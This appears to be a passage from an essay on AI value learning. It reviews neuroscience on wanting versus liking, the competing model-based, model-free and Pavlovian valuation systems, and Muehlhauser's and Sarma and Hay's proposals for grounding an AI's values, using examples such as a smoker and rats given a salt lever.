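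In *Neurally Revealed Preference and Beliefs over Resolving Uncertainty*, Bucher, Yan and colleagues take up this idea by extending economists' methods to brain activity. They treat activity in the ventral striatum, which responds to prediction errors, as data that can reveal what a person expects, just as choices can. Caplin and Dean's axioms for prediction errors take a similar approach. Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that this is a good theory of the ventral striatum but uses "preference" in a different sense from economists.

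Douglas Bernheim is more sceptical than Camerer about what neuroeconomics has achieved, but he rejects the claim that brain data are irrelevant in principle. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), he and Rangel keep choice as the basis for judging what is good for people, but propose disregarding some choices. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look the wrong way. Their choice doesn't show that they wanted to be hit, because they misread the situation. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that evidence about how the brain processes information could identify less obvious mistakes of this kind. In their 2004 model of addiction, they assume that cues can put addicts into a "hot" mode in which they take the drug regardless of what they would otherwise prefer.

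This answer is the most useful one for a value learner because it explains how brain data could correct a choice, not just predict it. But the correction depends on evidence that the process went wrong, and a subjective value signal doesn't provide that evidence. The signal may be just as strong when the smoker misjudges what a cigarette will do for her as when she judges it correctly.

Suppose a company trains a program on the smoker's brain activity and her purchases until it predicts every packet she buys. As with Christiano's perfectly accurate model of behaviour, an AI that relied on this program could only imitate her. A less accurate program doesn't help. If it predicts that she will leave the kiosk without cigarettes, and she buys them, the prediction might reflect what she really values, but the program will be trained to correct it as an error. The company could follow Bernheim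 and Rangel and train the program only on choices she makes when there are no cigarettes in sight. The program might then give much better advice, but only because someone had decided before training to trust those choices over her others.

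## Wanting and liking

Anyone who trusts the smoker's choices only when no cigarettes are in sight must think that seeing a packet does more than give her information. In a theory from the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues, liking and wanting are separate, though people usually treat them as the same thing. Liking is the pleasure of having something. Wanting, also called incentive salience, is the pull of a cue or object, which grabs attention and draws a person or animal closer whether or not they expect to enjoy what follows.

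Berridge puts "wanting" in quotation marks because he means incentive salience, not wanting in the everyday sense. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that incentive salience need not involve a conscious goal. In the ordinary sense, people want things because they judge that they would be good. The two kinds of wanting usually coincide, but a smoker who has decided to quit wants, in the ordinary sense, to walk past the kiosk, while incentive salience pulls her towards it.

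### Telling them apart

Researchers measure wanting by effort and approach, for example by how hard a rat works at a lever for food. In people, they sometimes use reaction times in forced choices between foods. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* reports that in lean people this measure didn't fall after eating the way hunger did.

Liking is harder to measure in animals, because a rat that seeks out sugar may only want it. Berridge measured it by watching faces. Human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and apes, monkeys and rats do much the same. If the experimenter runs the liquid into a rat's mouth through a tube, the rat doesn't have to do anything to get it, so its face can show liking even if the rat doesn't want the liquid.

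Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recall that in the 1980s they shared the common view that dopamine produces pleasure, so they expected rats to enjoy sugar less without dopamine. But drugs that block dopamine receptors did not change the rats' reactions to sweetness. Berridge's group then used a toxin to destroy 98–99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, yet their faces showed normal liking when sugar water ran into their mouths. The rats could also learn to dislike the sweet taste, and gaped at it after the researchers trained them to associate it with illness.

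Raising dopamine changes effort too. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reviews studies in which rats with extra dopamine ran more eagerly towards sweets and worked harder for food. It concludes that changing dopamine does not reliably change liking in animals or people. Liking seems to depend partly on small areas elsewhere in the brain. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obesity* describes one such area in the ventral pallidum, beneath the striatum. An opioid drug there makes rats show more liking for sweets, and damage there makes them react with disgust.

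Mice can learn about rewards without dopamine. According to *Dopamine in the Brain*, mice genetically engineered to lack it learned where to find food in a maze if they first received caffeine, which roused them without dopamine. After a drug restored their dopamine, they showed what they had learned. This is evidence against the view that all reward learning depends on dopamine prediction errors.

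A possible rival explanation of the effects on effort is that dopamine makes animals mind work less, without changing how attractive they find the food. *Putting desire on a budget* describes work by Salamone and colleagues, who found that changes in dopamine did not alter which food rats preferred when no work was required. When the preferred food did require work, extra dopamine made the rats willing to do more work for it. If this explanation is right, a value learner that measured wanting by effort would confuse someone who wants a thing more with someone who minds the work less.

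Whether the facial reactions measure pleasure is also debatable. In 1978, Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren found that rats still make them after surgery has disconnected the brainstem from the rest of the brain, which suggests that they are a reflex, like sneezing. Berridge's side can reply that an intact animal's reaction to the same taste changes with illness, bodily state, and drugs delivered to the ventral pallidum. People's reports of their own pleasure also support the results from rats. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, rate sugar and milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they are apathetic about getting them.

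This reply is fairly convincing for food, where licking the lips is a sign of liking. But people don't show that reaction to a pension or a friendship, so researchers mostly have to ask them how much they like such things, and self-reports are among the things that brain data were supposed to check.

### The salt lever

Wanting can also conflict with what an animal has learned. Mike Robinson (not the Terry Robinson of the addiction theory) and Berridge showed this in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013). They taught 12 rats that whenever a certain metal lever slid out of the wall, a tube would squirt water three times as salty as the sea into their mouths. A second lever was followed by sugar water and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves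 against the opposite wall.

One night the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a shortage of sodium, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day the salt lever appeared, but no salt followed. The rats approached the lever the first time they saw it that day, sniffed and gnawed it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and ignored the third. Several days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the salt lever partly repelled them again, though they had not tasted the solution since the day they craved it.

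Ordinary learning from prediction errors cannot explain the rats' first approach to the lever. They had learned the lever's value from dozens of disgusting mouthfuls, and only new, pleasant mouthfuls could have made that value positive. Seeing the lever without salt would at best have raised its value to zero.

However, the experiment doesn't separate wanting from liking. Over 80% of the rats showed facial signs of liking while the salt lever was out, before they had tasted salt in the new state. When they received salt later that day, they showed 40 times as many of these signs as on any previous day. So wanting and liking reversed together, contrary to the rats' memories of the salt.

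It is also not certain that dopamine was responsible. Mike Robinson and Berridge found increased activity in dopamine-related areas when rats in need of salt saw the lever. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not change salt appetite. The evidence that a cue's pull can change without new learning is therefore stronger than the evidence about which chemical changes it.

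Another line of research seems to point the other way. In experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, rats learned to press a lever for sugar water, then acquired an aversion to the drink. They kept pressing as before until they tasted it again. A LessWrong post, *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, starts from this apparent contradiction. Mike Robinson and Berridge suggest that the cue explains the difference. A distinctive object that has always come before salt can become attractive at once, whereas a rat that relies on its memory of how good an action's results were has to experience the new results first.

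### Rescaling a stored value

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, added the state of the body to the equations of reinforcement learning. In their model the stored values stay as they are. When the animal meets a cue, a factor $\kappa$ (kappa) adjusts the reward associated with it. This factor is 1 if the animal is in the same state as when it learned, more than 1 if hunger or a drug makes the reward more attractive, and between 0 and 1 if the animal has had enough. The wanting $W$ that a cue triggers is

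$$W(s_t) = \tilde r(r_t, \kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1}),$$

where $r_t$ is the learned reward, $V(s_{t+1})$ is the stored value of what comes next, and $\tilde r$ is the adjusted reward. Zhang and colleagues adjust the reward in one of two ways:

$$\tilde r = \kappa r_t \quad \text{or} \quad \tilde r = r_t + \log \kappa.$$

Suppose the salt lever has a learned reward of −1.3, nothing of value comes after the salt, and salt deprivation raises $\kappa$ to 5. Multiplying the reward by $\kappa$ gives −6.5, so the rat should find the lever five times as repulsive. Adding $\ln 5$, about 1.6, instead gives +0.3, so the rat approaches. Zhang and colleagues therefore use addition when something bad becomes good, and multiplication when something good becomes better or worse.

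Letting $\kappa$ be negative instead would have reversed the order of the rewards. If three salt solutions had values of −1, −2 and −3, multiplying by −1 would make the most disgusting one the most attractive. Addition raises all three values and keeps the mildest solution ranked highest.

The model is loosely specified in places. Researchers must know whether the reward changes sign before choosing the formula, and they infer $\kappa$ from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. With base-10 logarithms, the rat in the example would still avoid the lever. Zhang and colleagues call their model an incremental step, which seems fair.

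When $\kappa$ is a multiplier, it scales only the reward immediately ahead. Suppose a cigarette has a reward of 1 for a smoker, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and craving raises $\kappa$ to 3. Her wanting is only 0.9 on her way to the kiosk, one step before she sees the packet, and rises to 3 when she is in front of it. If keeping her promise to quit is worth 2 to her throughout, she can set out sincerely intending to buy only a newspaper and still buy cigarettes when she sees them.

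Zhang and colleagues support this with an experiment in which rats learned that one cue led to a second cue and then to sugar. Neurons in the ventral pallidum normally responded most to the first cue, as they would if they signalled prediction errors. After amphetamine, which raises dopamine, the response shifted towards the second cue, which came just before the sugar. The shift appeared as soon as the rats met the cues on amphetamine, and the response to the sugar itself did not grow. In related experiments, amphetamine in the nucleus accumbens made rats press harder for sugar, but only during the about 30 seconds that a sugar cue was present.

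Stored values are therefore a poor record of what an animal wants now. An AI that had read these values perfectly from the rats' brains on the morning of the salt test would have kept the salt lever away from them. It would also have needed $\kappa$, and a separate $\kappa$ for each kind of reward, since the need for salt didn't make the sugar lever more attractive. Even then, it would know only what the rats wanted in their current state. For the smoker, the AI has to decide whether the 0.9 or the 3 is the better guide, and the model gives no reason to prefer either.

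### Addiction and Parkinson's disease

Terry Robinson and Berridge used the distinction in 1993 to explain addiction. They proposed that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people more sensitive to drugs and the cues that go with them, and that the change can last for years. In their theory, wanting grows while liking stays the same or declines. In a study that followed drinkers for ten years, those who developed an alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, but their liking for it remained high and stable.

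The theory also explains why cravings come and go. Terry Robinson and Berridge mention that flight attendants who smoke typically feel little craving during a long flight, when smoking is impossible, and begin to crave a cigarette as landing approaches. If craving were only the distress of withdrawal, it should build steadily from take-off.

People may not notice their own wanting. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a dose of cocaine too low to feel, or another for salt water. They said both were worthless, and often insisted that they had tried both equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. An AI that relied on their answers would have concluded that they had no preference.

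Parkinson's disease provides some of the best human evidence because doctors treat it with drugs that act on the dopamine system. Unmedicated patients are less likely than other people to develop addictions. But up to 45% of patients who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may experience strong new urges, which sometimes turn into compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or pursuit of sex. Some patients also crave L-dopa, a drug that the brain turns into dopamine, and visit several neurologists to get more of it, though they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do. The amount of dopamine that L-dopa released in these patients correlated with how much they said they wanted the drug, but not with how much they liked it.

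It would be odd to say that a prescription gave these patients a new value, and that an AI should therefore help them gamble. Their case is clearer than the smoker's because their urge has a known start and cause. But an outside cause doesn't by itself discredit a desire. If someone regains her interest in painting because of an antidepressant, the drug's role is not a reason for her to ignore that interest.

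Other theories of addiction emphasise withdrawal, habit or weak self-control, and Terry Robinson and Berridge accept that all three play a part. They argue that habit isn't the main explanation, because people with addictions often have to improvise to find money and a dealer. Some researchers question whether Robinson and Berridge's own theory applies to opioids, arguing that opioid use doesn't require the dopamine system. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) reply that it can, though they admit that this is controversial. In an earlier review, they cited evidence that cues for heroin and fentanyl activate dopamine neurons in rats, but conceded that opioids may differ a good deal in how much dopamine they release.

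### Electrodes

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a current through an electrode in their own brains. Lever pressing measures wanting rather than liking, but many people concluded that the electrodes were in the brain's pleasure centres. When Berridge and Elliot Valenstein later tested electrical stimulation that made rats eat more, the rats showed no more liking for sweet tastes than before.

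A few people have had such electrodes too. In 1972, the psychiatrist Robert Heath described a young man, known as B-19, who pressed his button up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the researchers took it away. Heath reported that the man felt pleasure, but Berridge has questioned whether pleasure was what kept him pressing. In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with an electrode for chronic pain who stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the device, and then demanded it back. These are single cases, and Heath's experiments are notorious, so they can't settle how much pleasure such stimulation gives. The woman's requests are still instructive, because an AI that followed whichever was most recent would alternately restrict her access to the device and restore it.

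Recent animal experiments show wanting with no apparent pleasure. Terry Robinson and Berridge describe rats exposed to a metal rod that gave them mildly painful shocks. Normally a rat avoids the rod after one or two shocks. When researchers used light to activate cells in the amygdala at each encounter, the rats kept returning to touch the rod and climbed over a barrier to reach it, although the shocks remained unpleasant to them. Pairing the same stimulation with sugar made rats pursue sugar and ignore cocaine, and pairing it with cocaine had the opposite effect.

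### Which one an AI should learn

An AI that promotes what people want, in this sense, would buy cigarettes for the smoker and give the rats the electrified rod. It would also misread gamblers. Rats are more attracted to a cue that leads to a reward half the time than to one that always does, so an AI that measured attraction might conclude that people prefer uncertain rewards to reliable ones.

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, therefore concentrates on liking. He thinks the values that matter to people involve liking, and that wanting without liking may be closer to an undesired compulsion. He calls this "only a preliminary conjecture". The conjecture gives the right result for the smoker, who no longer enjoys cigarettes. But it doesn't help with the drinkers in the ten-year study, who enjoyed alcohol as much as ever, because an AI that promoted what they liked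 would keep giving them alcohol.

Liking also seems to leave out much of what people care about. A father who gets up at three every morning for a crying baby doesn't enjoy it, and an AI that promotes liking might reasonably suggest a night nurse. But it might also have advised him against having the child, if it expected the sleepless nights to outweigh the pleasures, and most parents would think it had misunderstood them. A rower who trains through the winter may hate most sessions and hope to enjoy winning. If she comes last every year and still doesn't regret it, pleasure can't explain why rowing matters to her, and the AI could have given her more pleasure with hot baths. Taken to the extreme, promoting liking would mean putting everyone in Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies any experience one likes. A martyr who dies rather than recant has no later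 pleasure to look forward to, unless he expects a reward in heaven.

Sotala has an answer, because his notion of liking includes the good or bad feeling that comes with an idea, as well as pleasure in having something. The father feels tenderness at the thought of his child, the rower is proud to think of herself as a rower, and the martyr finds the thought of recanting unbearable. This broader notion covers all three cases, but it isn't what Berridge measured. The experiments with sugar don't show that feelings about ideas are independent of dopamine, or that they are a better guide than wanting. The smoker may feel good at the thought of a cigarette that she wouldn't enjoy, and if that counts as liking, the AI again has reason to buy her cigarettes.

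Incentive salience doesn't describe the martyr any better. If someone leaves his cell door open, he stays even though the door may attract him strongly. *Acknowledging human preference types to support value learning*, a proposal posted on LessWrong, adds a third type of preference, approving, to liking and wanting. One of its examples is a robot whose employer is on a diet but still enjoys sugary food. Approval describes the martyr well, and also the smoker's wish to quit. But people can approve of things without ever acting on them, whereas the martyr acts on his beliefs about what recanting would mean. Zhang and colleagues attribute this ordinary kind of wanting to a separate system, which represents goals and the actions that would achieve them.

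## Goals, habits and reflexes as separate sources of value

According to an influential theory, three systems assign values to what a person might do. The model-based system, which represents goals, works out the consequences of an action and how good they are now. The model-free system relies on a stored average of how the action turned out before. The Pavlovian system makes a person or animal approach or avoid a cue automatically, whether or not that helps. As the smoker passes the kiosk, she may foresee the broken promise, reach for her purse out of habit, and drift towards the packets because they are in front of her. If different systems produce these tendencies, an AI might serve her better by relying on only one. Luke Muehlhauser suggested in *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* (2012) that it should rely on the model-based system.

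### One lever, three values

Muehlhauser took the theory from a 2011 chapter by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, whose example is a lever that delivers cheese. Suppose a piece of cheese is worth 10 to a hungry rat and every press delivers one piece. During training, the rat presses the lever 80% of the times it is present. Researchers then feed the rat cheese in another cage and make it ill, so cheese is now worth −5. The next day the rat sees the lever again.

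The model-based system represents that pressing leads to cheese and looks up the cheese's current value, so the value of pressing drops to −5 at once. The model-free system stores a single number for pressing, which contains no information about cheese, so the illness can't change it. The number stays at 10 until the rat presses again and eats the cheese. If each result corrects the stored value by half the error, the first piece of cheese lowers it to 2.5 and the second to −1.25.

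The Pavlovian value belongs to the sight of the lever, not to pressing it. *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) models it as the average reward the animal has received in a situation, whatever it did there. For this rat the average is 8, because it got no cheese a fifth of the time. The value makes the rat approach the lever, even if it has never been rewarded for approaching. *Values and actions in aversion* (Dayan and Seymour) describes such responses as powerful but inflexible alternatives to learned actions, and says that evolution has specified these responses in advance.

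| System | What has the value | Before the illness | After the illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | Pressing, because of the cheese it brings | 10 | −5 |
| Model-free | Pressing, because of past results | 10 | 10 |
| Pavlovian | The sight of the lever | 8 | 8 |

The last 8 is the least certain number in the table. The rats that suddenly approached the salt lever had learned nothing new about it, so perhaps illness can also make a lever repulsive immediately. *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making* (O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli) reports evidence that Pavlovian learning has both a model-based and a model-free form, which would make four systems.

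### How control passes between systems

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, asked why a brain would have both model-based and model-free valuation, and which should control behaviour when they disagree. They proposed that each is more accurate in some circumstances, and that the brain uses whichever is less uncertain at the time.

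In their model, the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the action leads to situation $s'$. At the end of the task, the value is simply the reward $R(s)$ for ending up there. The model-based system learns $T$ and $R$ and calculates $Q$ when it needs it, by searching through the tree of possible futures. The model-free system stores $Q$ and never learns $T$.

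Tree search makes good use of experience. Once a rat discovers that a lever brings cheese, every route to the lever becomes more valuable. But large trees force the brain to take shortcuts, and each step of the search adds error. The model-free system instead looks up a stored value, which adds almost no error. However, it updates the value of an early action from the stored value of the next one, so new information takes many trials to spread, and some stored values may be out of date.

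Daw and colleagues measure uncertainty by the variance of each estimate. Suppose that early in training the variance is 0.01 for the model-based estimate and 0.03 for the model-free one. The rat then acts on the model-based value, even if the model-free value is higher. After long training the variances might be 0.008 and 0.005, so the rat acts on the model-free value instead. Neither variance falls to zero, because the world may have changed since the rat last checked.

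### Devaluation in rats

The main evidence comes from experiments like the example with cheese. Researchers train hungry rats to press a lever for food, then make the food less valuable by letting the rats eat their fill of it or by pairing it with illness. They then count presses without delivering any food, so the rats can't learn from new results. After moderate training, rats whose food was devalued press much less than rats whose food kept its value, but after extensive training, devaluation makes little difference.

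Daw and colleagues used their theory to explain two exceptions. Rats that have learned to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training. The theory's explanation is that their experience is spread over more actions, which harms the stored values more. The rats' visits to the food tray also remain sensitive, which the theory explains by the tray being only one step from the food, so that evaluating a visit takes little search. Daw and colleagues admit the evidence for the second exception is less persuasive.

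Damage to different brain areas can produce either pattern. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, or to its dopamine supply, learn the task fairly normally but stay sensitive to devaluation however long they train. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the rat's prefrontal cortex, makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to devaluation. Each system can apparently control behaviour without the other.

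The theory also offers an explanation for why Dickinson and Balleine's rats stopped pressing for the drink only after tasting it again. Daw and colleagues suggest that the taste makes the model-based system's estimate more certain, so that this system can take control. The usual view is that the rats have to taste the drink for the model-based system to learn its new value. Daw and colleagues predict that rats whose model-free system no longer works will stop pressing without tasting the drink again.

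If an AI tried to learn a rat's values by watching it press a lever, a long-trained rat would mislead it. The AI might keep bringing cheese to an animal that refuses to eat it. A devaluation test would reveal the mistake, and a recording of brain activity that showed which system was in control might reveal it too. Daw and colleagues expect activity in each system to reflect the action that system would select, even while the other system controls behavior.

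### Chicks, pigeons and cream buns

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, put 40 hungry chicks one at a time in a straight runway with a familiar food cup that moved in the same direction as the chick. For 20 chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking towards it, and they performed well. For the other 20, the cup moved twice as far as they did, so it got further away when they walked towards it and caught up with them when they walked away. These chicks could not learn to run away from the food to get it.

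Pigeons make a similar mistake. If a key lights up before food arrives, they begin to peck the key, although the food comes whatever they do. In 1969, Williams and Williams withheld the food whenever a pigeon pecked. The birds pecked less but didn't stop, so they missed food they would have received by not pecking.

Dayan and colleagues show how this can happen. Let withholding a peck earn 1 and pecking earn 0, and suppose that the pigeon has learned this. Its average reward so far is $v$, and the Pavlovian response has a weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1. The pigeon's overall tendency to withhold is then proportional to

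$$(1-\omega) - \omega v.$$

If $\omega$ is two thirds and the pigeon has earned food every time, the result is $\tfrac13 - \tfrac23 = -\tfrac13$, so it will probably peck. Success makes the pigeon expect food, and expecting food makes it peck. It ends up pecking on half of the trials, because the two terms are equal at $v = \tfrac12$. In a simulation with $\omega = 0.2$, the simulated pigeon withheld its peck nearly every time, and with $\omega = 0.8$ it did so only about 40% of the time.

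In this model, the pigeon's learned choices and its Pavlovian response both serve the goal of getting food, and no separate system values lit keys. But the Pavlovian system has very few actions available, mainly approach and withdrawal. Dayan and colleagues suggest that some human failures of self-control are similar, as when someone on the way to work goes into a bakery because of a cream bun. Other theorists say that people in such cases give too much weight to immediate rewards. Dayan and colleagues don't reject that explanation entirely, since people also discount the future inconsistently in tasks that offer nothing to approach.

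The difference matters to an AI that helps the smoker. If she buys cigarettes because she cares little about her future health, the AI might conclude that smoking is a reasonable choice by her own standards. If she buys them because she sees the packets, it should choose a route that avoids the kiosk.

### The two-step task

Experiments on rats and birds can't show how far the theory applies to people. The best-known human test is a gambling game that Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (Kool and colleagues, 2017) describes the original version as having two stages. In the first, the player chooses between two options, say A and B. A leads to room 1 with a 70% chance and to room 2 with a 30% chance, while B does the reverse. In each room, the player picks one of two further options, whose chances of paying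 off change slowly.

Suppose a player chooses A, lands in room 2, which is the less likely result of A, and wins. A model-free learner would choose A again because A was followed by a win. A model-based learner would switch to B because B is more likely to lead to room 2. If the best option in room 1 now wins 40% of the time and the best in room 2 wins 60%, A is worth $0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.46$ and B is worth 0.54.

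Daw's group found signs of both model-free and model-based learning. People tended to repeat a first choice that had been rewarded, as a model-free learner would, but the tendency depended on whether the reward had come by the usual route, as it would for a model-based learner. The brain scans were harder to reconcile with two separate systems. Theorists had assigned prediction errors to model-free learning, but the activity in the striatum that resembled them also reflected model-based values.

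### Doubts about the division

Later work has made the human evidence look weaker. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which they tried to create habits in people by training them for longer, as researchers do with rats. All five failed because the extra training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation. This leaves researchers without a reliable way to create a habit in the laboratory and compare it with a goal, though it doesn't show that a smoker with years of practice has no habits.

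In 2020, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare challenged the usual reading of the two-step task. When they explained the game in more detail, people's choices became mostly model-based, with little if any simple model-free influence. Their simulations also showed that players who used only model-based reasoning but misunderstood the rules could appear to mix the two systems, and many real participants did misunderstand the game. The apparent second source of value may therefore have been a false belief. A value learner would have to treat a false belief differently from a source of value, since people generally want help correcting their false beliefs.

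Another objection draws on Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, who argue that habits may be simple links between a situation and a response, with no value attached. They also think model-based and model-free learning largely overlap in the brain and may both contribute to a single goal-directed system. On this view, the smoker reaches for her purse without any part of her brain having rated the cigarette highly, and an AI can ignore the habit without overruling a value. But an AI couldn't keep her goals and discard her model-free values, because those values would be part of how she pursues goals.

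Some of the researchers who developed the theory describe the division as a matter of degree. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, call it "likely to be a spectrum", and Dayan and Berridge (2014) mention intermediate points between model-based and model-free control. The 2005 paper had already pointed out that a brain could search through some of the future steps and use stored values for the rest. When the smoker plans her evening, she probably doesn't imagine a party minute by minute, but relies on how good parties have been. If she smoked at all of them, the stored value of a party includes the value of the cigarettes, and even her most careful plans use that stored value.

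### Muehlhauser's proposal

Muehlhauser was looking for something to use in coherent extrapolated volition, AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. One obstacle is that human choices break the axioms of rational choice, for example when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function that ranks the three options can describe such choices. Muehlhauser suggested that people might still have a utility function, hidden by the way the brain makes choices.

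1. Human choices are inconsistent because three valuation systems conflict and all of them contribute to choice.
2. On reflection, people would reject the valuations of the model-free and Pavlovian systems.
3. The model-based system has something like a utility function.
4. An AI should therefore extrapolate the preferences of the model-based system.

He made this argument tentatively. He wrote that nobody knew how the three systems combine to produce a choice, whether they influence one another beforehand, or whether the model-based system really uses a coherent utility function. He thought it was too early to say whether the idea would be useful. In the comments he called the result "extremely weak and preliminary", and he revised a statement that he would embrace the model-based system's preferences, saying instead that he might.

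The experiments with rats and chicks support the claim that valuations can conflict, but it is less clear that *values* do. Daw and colleagues say that their two controllers are "pursuing identical rational ends", and Dayan notes in his chapter that the three systems can favour different choices even if they share one utility function. In the lever example, the rat may now have only one attitude to cheese, dislike, in which case two of the numbers in the table are out of date. If most conflicts are like this, rejecting the model-free and Pavlovian valuations loses little, which helps Muehlhauser's case. But people's inconsistent choices could also come from a single system. One commenter suggested that the three systems might be one that behaves inconsistently in unusual cases, and later work on the two-step task has made this more plausible.

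In a talk reported in Sensorimotor AI's *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis* (2026), Amitai Shenhav went further. He argued that the brain most likely has only one objective function, and that the Pavlovian system determines what people want. He was being deliberately provocative, but if he is right, Muehlhauser's AI would ignore the only system that determines what people want.

### Rejecting habits and reflexes

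If they thought about it, people would surely reject the other two systems in a case like the poisoned cheese, where the stored value is wrong. But they might also approve of having habits. Another commenter pointed out that someone in a supermarket could spend half an hour comparing two products or just buy the usual one, and that buying the usual one can be rational. Kool and colleagues (2018) note that model-based methods inevitably take more time and resources than looking up a stored value. A person who accepts this will reject her habits only when they give bad results, so an AI would need some way to recognise those results.

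Yudkowsky was suspicious of the proposal because it would make the problem so much easier. He imagined someone announcing afterwards that "Love and friendship were actually in the other two!" A commenter who described his thinking as sometimes borderline sociopathic suspected that habits and reflexes might be all that had kept him from doing anything ugly. Someone else reported that the part of his mind that does arithmetic would happily kill a million people to save a million and ten, and that the feeling that this is wrong seemed to come from an urge to avoid something unpleasant.

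A defender could reply that love also appears among a person's goals. A father picks up his crying daughter before he has thought about it, but he also plans for her education, and an AI that served only his plans would still look after her. This seems right, but his plans alone may give her too little weight. A commenter explained that natural selection acted only on the combined output of all the systems, so the planning system's own values could be too low. In the commenter's example, an outcome is really worth at least 20 to us, but the planning system rates it at 5 because some other system has always supplied the remaining 15. If the outcome is an evening with a friend and the alternative is an evening's work worth 12, the person sees her friend. An AI that used only the planning system's number would choose the work.

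Adding the numbers assumes that the systems value things on one scale. Critics deny that they do, and *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making* defends a refined version of the assumption. Without a common scale, the sum would be meaningless, but the planning system might still be incomplete without the others.

One commenter preferred to combine the model-based and Pavlovian systems. An AI would first represent the things the Pavlovian system draws a person towards as goals in a model, then extrapolate all the goals together. This is safer because it keeps the father's response to his daughter. It also keeps the smoker's attraction to the packet, so the AI would have to decide between them when extrapolating.

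Muehlhauser's own version already relies heavily on extrapolation. When a critic said that people would reject most of what all three systems produce, Muehlhauser agreed, because he meant to endorse only an extrapolation of the model-based preferences. The critic also doubted that one could extract preferences from the brain first and correct them afterwards. Muehlhauser conceded that this two-step process "still looks incoherent" to him and mentioned alternatives, such as letting uploaded copies of some people reason about their preferences for a million subjective years. Those alternatives would not obviously require knowing which of the three systems a preference came from.

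### Where a planner gets its ends

The claim that the model-based system has something like a utility function could be trivially true. A function that rewards whatever the person does fits any behaviour, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's rational pair. A commenter called this the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", because it is chosen afterwards to fit the behaviour. Muehlhauser needs a function that the brain actually uses when it plans.

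The devaluation experiments suggest that planning uses current values of outcomes. But another commenter objected that a procedure for maximising utility is not itself a utility function, since three procedures could maximise the same function, or one procedure could maximise three different functions. The equation from the 2005 paper separates the procedure from the function. The search uses $T$, the probabilities of moving from one situation to the next, and picks the best action at each step. The reward $R$ specifies which endings are good. If $R$ for cheese changes from 1 to 0, the same search, with the same knowledge of the cage, produces a rat that leaves the lever alone.

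So the model-based system's search could serve almost any end, including getting a cigarette. A smoker who remembers a shop that is still open at midnight and crosses town to reach it is using that system very well. An AI that always trusted the system would help her find the shop. To side with her wish to quit, the AI would have to prefer some of her planned ends to others, and the distinction between the three systems gives no reason to do so.

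The ends may at least be easier to find in a planner than in a model-free learner. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes a hypothetical model-based agent whose source code has one data structure for its model of the world and another for its value function. A programmer might not understand either but could tell them apart. If the brain has a similar arrangement, researchers could look for the part that holds the values. Muehlhauser's quotations from Dayan describe the utilities in that part as "motivationally-sensitive", so what the researchers found would depend on whether the person was hungry or craving a cigarette at the time.

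A commenter asked where the model-based system's ultimate goals come from. A later reader proposed an answer based on Steven Byrnes's account of the brain. In that account, the system Muehlhauser calls Pavlovian provides the only original signal of what is good or bad, and the rest of the brain forms its ideas of value by learning to predict that signal. Yudkowsky's suspicion would then be correct, because the value of love and friendship, like that of cheese, would originate outside the planner. The planner could still represent these goals and pursue them intelligently, but an AI would have to study the innate drives behind them to learn why a person has them or how they might change.

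## Innate drives as the starting point of human values

The goals people plan for may come from innate drives, the genetically specified sources of reward or aversion such as hunger and the need for company. Sarma and Hay (2016) propose in *Mammalian Value Systems* that an AI could therefore start from a list of drives and learn the rest by watching people. They informally divide human values into three parts: values that people share with other mammals, human cognition, and several millennia of social and cultural history. On this view, a father's wish to send his daughter to a good school combines a mammal's care for its young, the human ability to think fifteen years ahead, and the invention of schools.

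Sarma and Hay think that human values include more than mammalian ones. In their view, history produced much of what people call values, such as the customs around preparing food, and an AI might learn these as children do, without living through the history. In their thought experiment, an AI with a mammalian core analyses all of human literature and cinema and gradually comes to reflect the subtler parts of human life.

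The mammalian part draws on the work of Jaak Panksepp, a neuroscientist who studied emotion in animals. He and Lucy Biven describe seven emotional systems that all mammals have.

| System | What it does | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
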